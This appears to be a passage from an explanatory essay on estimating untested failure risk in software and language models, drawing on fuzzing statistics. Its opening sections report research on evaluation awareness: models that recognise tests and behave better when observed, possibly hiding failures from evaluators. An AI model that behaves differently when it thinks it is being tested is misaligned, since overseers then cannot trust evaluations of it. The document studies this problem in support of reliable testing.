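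Developers can also intervene in a model's activations. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, and Ivanov quotes the result. When Anthropic suppressed one internal representation of being tested, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate above Claude Opus 4.5's but below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing other such representations, or random ones, had much smaller effects. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that it could not learn much about the same model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no access to the model's internals.

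Other results point to a smaller effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence mixed. It cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added remarks about testing to the reasoning of open-weight models and found that this had little influence on their benchmark answers. Perhaps the answers were already fixed before the remarks were added, or perhaps the models would answer these benchmarks in much the same way outside a test. The overview also describes models that scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work. These models never mentioned being tested, so counting such mentions would miss the effect.

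*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports earlier work in which increasing or decreasing test awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. A model that takes a scenario for fiction might do something it would refuse to do if it thought the scenario was real. Recognising a test can therefore cause failures that would not occur in real use, as well as hide failures that would.

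Even developers find it hard to measure whether a model recognises a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, but a second measure suggested the opposite. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that the company seemed confident the second measure was wrong. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic attributed most of the rise to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. OpenAI found that some models reasoned about their situation so elaborately that it was hard to say whether they believed they were in a test or in training.

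Metamorphic testing offers little protection against a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, because the model will behave well on both the original question and the paraphrase, and the comparison will pass. More realistic tests should help, but a fuzzer's altered inputs tend to become stranger as the search goes on, which may make them easier to recognise as tests.

A test that finds no failures therefore becomes harder to interpret as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and tells readers to consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. METR writes that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. In its view, a traditional test before release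 can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

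## Estimating how much remains untested

A tester whose campaign found no faults still needs to know how much it missed. The fifth premise of coverage-guided fuzzing is that coverage helps to estimate this.

### The missing total

Calculating a coverage percentage requires a total. A compiler can count every branch in a program, but no input will reach some of them, such as a check for an error that earlier code has already ruled out. If 300 of a program's 1,000 branches are unreachable, a fuzzer that reports 70% coverage has already reached every branch it can.

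*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains why no tool can calculate the reachable total for every program. A programmer can turn a requirement into a branch that runs only when the program violates it. A tool that could always tell whether such a branch was reachable could also tell whether any program meets its requirements, which no general procedure can do. Approximations can be badly wrong. Google's fuzzing service uses a tool that traces which functions can call which others, but in most of the 138 projects in the study, fuzzers had already run more functions than the tool counted as reachable.

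Waiting for coverage to stop rising doesn't reveal the total either. Coverage often seems to level off, after about 48 hours according to Borgolte, but Liyanage and colleagues found a clear ceiling for only one of 32 programs in week-long runs of 11 fuzzers. For 22 of the programs, each tenfold increase in running time added roughly the same amount of coverage.

Fuzzilicon's 16.27% coverage figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. Even full coverage of the reachable addresses would not rule out faults in them.

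### Kinds of behaviour seen only once

Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey rainforest insects without a list of the species there. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to fuzzing by treating each test as a captured insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. If many species have turned up only once, the survey has probably missed many others.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts a number on this. If *n* is the number of tests and *f*₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

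chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*.

To see why, imagine running one more test after the first *n*. It shows something new only if its kind appears exactly once among all *n* + 1 tests. If the tests are independent and come from one fixed distribution, any of them could equally well have come last, so the chance that the last test shows something new is the expected share of tests whose kind appears only once. With thousands of tests, one more barely changes that share, so the tester can estimate it from the tests already run.

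If 10,000 tests reveal 40 kinds of behaviour exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. The tester can expect a new kind after about 250 more tests. Among a million requests from the same distribution, about 4,000 would show behaviour of a kind that the 10,000 tests had missed.

The same figure can put an upper limit on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next test exposes a fault when none has done so yet. If the tester always classes faulty behaviour separately from correct behaviour, the first fault will be a new kind of behaviour, so its chance of appearing is no higher than the chance of any new kind appearing.

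Böhme ran AFL on an image library and counted each path through the program as one kind of behavior, separating paths that crashed from those that did not. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes and seen 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated upper limit of about 7 in a million on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. After a day and 124.8 million inputs, it had seen 95 paths exactly once, which lowered the limit to about 0.8 in a million.

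These probabilities don't show how many kinds remain unseen. A 0.4% chance could come from one unseen kind that appears once in 250 tests, or from 4,000 kinds that each appear once in a million. To estimate the number of kinds, Böhme used the species formula that Bhardwaj later applied to the paths of AI agents. After 12 hours, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths, of which AFL had found 77.6%. After a week, the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. By that figure, AFL had already found 91% of the paths at 12 hours.

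Estimates of the total can also be too low. In larger trials by Liyanage and colleagues, fuzzers went on to exceed the totals predicted by every estimator tried. When the true total is unknown, it is hard to know which estimators to trust. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes testing them on artificial programs built so that the reachable parts are known.

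### What counts as the same kind

Good–Turing estimation doesn't require a full list of states, which helps with neural networks because they have no natural list. But the tester still needs a rule for deciding when two behaviours are the same kind, and the estimate depends on that rule.

Suppose a tester collects 10,000 responses from a chatbot. If the rule distinguishes only answers from refusals, both kinds will probably appear many times, and the estimate will be 0%. If any difference in wording counts as a new kind, nearly every response will be unique, and the estimate will be close to 100%. The rule must also separate faulty answers from correct ones, or the estimate won't put an upper limit on the residual risk. An answer with the wrong appeal deadline may look just like a correct one unless someone checks the date.

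One test can also show several kinds at once, which complicates the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program with a long, rarely used section. After 99 tests, four pieces of code have run exactly once, so the estimate is about 4%. The 100th test enters the long section and raises the number of pieces run exactly once to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one piece of code seen in no other test. There are three in this example, so the estimate is 3%.

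They compared the two methods on eight real programs, using a fuzzer without coverage feedback, and their method's median error was about a fifth of the ordinary estimate's. On the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. Their method's estimate fell to that level after 7 minutes, and the ordinary estimate did so after nearly 6 hours.

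Both methods greatly overestimated the chance of finding a bug, since most new code isn't faulty. On four programs with bugs, even the better method's estimates were typically 40 to 350 times too high. A limit this loose is still safe, but a tester relying on it may continue long after the risk has become acceptable.

### How a guided search biases the estimate

A coverage-guided fuzzer chooses each input based on earlier results, so its tests don't come from one fixed distribution. In the "HI!" program, changing one byte of "abc" can never cause the crash. Once the fuzzer has kept "HIc", each one-byte change has a 1 in 768 chance of causing it. The earlier tests could not have revealed that chance, but they still count towards *n* and lower the estimate.

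Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk in guided campaigns. Reducing the risk to the estimated level might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

They proposed two types of correction. One counts only the kinds seen once since the fuzzer last added a seed. The other makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed. When Lee and Böhme tested both on eight programs, the first was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and the second too high by a factor of about 70. Counting tests instead of pieces of code reduced the second figure to about 33. Part of the remaining error occurs because the method assigns a high default risk to seeds the fuzzer has not yet tried.

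Another proposal is to wait until the number of kinds seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, on the theory that feedback has little influence by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) describes a plan to test this by comparing guided and random fuzzers at that point.

Automated searches such as Rainbow Teaming have the same problem because they alter prompts that have already drawn unsafe answers from a model, so a tester can't apply the simple 0.4% calculation to the resulting prompts.

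### Estimating what a model has not yet shown

Researchers have used species statistics to estimate how many facts a language model could produce but has not. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to name mathematical theorems, 20 at a time, and repeated the request 30,000 times. They kept only names they could find in reference sources such as Wikipedia, and counted names that led to the same page as one theorem. They then used the number of theorems that appeared once, twice and so on to estimate how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers.

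They did this first for names containing "theorem", then for a broader group that also included lemmas, laws and nine other types of result. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Broader group named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |
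| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because GPT-4o was trained on more text. However, the estimates for the last two models can't all be right, because the estimated total for the broader group, which includes every theorem, is smaller than the total for theorems alone.

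The long extrapolation may be responsible. The team accurately predicted the contents of answers it had withheld, but these checks extended to at most three times the observed sample, while the totals in the table extend to 100 times. Böhme notes that ecological statisticians normally recommend extrapolating to no more than twice the sample size.

Clearer instructions and more random sampling raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. The estimates therefore describe what a model would produce under a particular prompt and sampling setting, rather than every theorem it could name.

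Theorems are easy to classify because they have names and reference pages. For open-ended questions, such as what a language model might be useful for, Li and colleagues grouped answers with similar embeddings, and had to choose the similarity cutoff. They leave open how to classify less structured knowledge, such as the techniques used in a proof.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Good–Turing estimates the chance of seeing anything new. A developer may instead want to know whether a particular behaviour that was absent from a small test will appear once the model has millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this question with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

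The researchers measured the probability that the model would show the behaviour in response to each test request, then looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of requests. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Their method assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests.

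| Requests | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7% |

In practice, they fitted a line to the ten highest values instead of using two points.

The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each. For four Claude models, the team used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000.

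The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These large ratios mostly involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute difference was below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

A behaviour that any single request is unlikely to draw out may still appear when many requests are made. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one request draws it out. When they started from 1,000 requests, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

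An outside tester would find the method harder to use. In most of the experiments, the team calculated the probability of a specific harmful text from the model's log-probabilities, which many providers withhold. In a smaller trial, they instead sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. But 100 answers will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tries, and the method depends on measuring such small probabilities.

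The tester must also name the behaviour in advance, so the forecast doesn't cover failures that nobody has thought of. Good–Turing estimation can account for unforeseen failures, but only as part of the overall probability of seeing something new.

### When real requests differ from the tests

All these estimates assume that future requests will come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose the council's testers send their chatbot 10,000 questions in English and get an estimate of 0.4%. If 5% of residents write in Polish, the estimate doesn't apply to them. More English tests might lower the estimate to 0.01% without making the Polish answers any safer. Böhme attaches the same condition to the AFL figures, which cover only the inputs that AFL could generate from its starting seeds.

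Jones and colleagues varied the number of requests but not their type. They suggest that developers draw their tests from past use or a small trial release, and update the forecasts as real requests arrive. This would help with the Polish questions once residents had started asking them, but it would help less if people began using the model for new purposes or the provider changed the model.

The risk from attackers is harder to estimate because they look for failures and adjust their requests to the model's answers. A prompt that ordinary users would send once in a billion requests may cause a failure every time, and an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly. The low estimate would still be correct for ordinary users but would not describe the risk from the attacker.

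A tester can search for such prompts directly, but Jones and colleagues point out that the search may find failures too rare to occur in use, or explore the wrong kind of input and miss failures that would occur.
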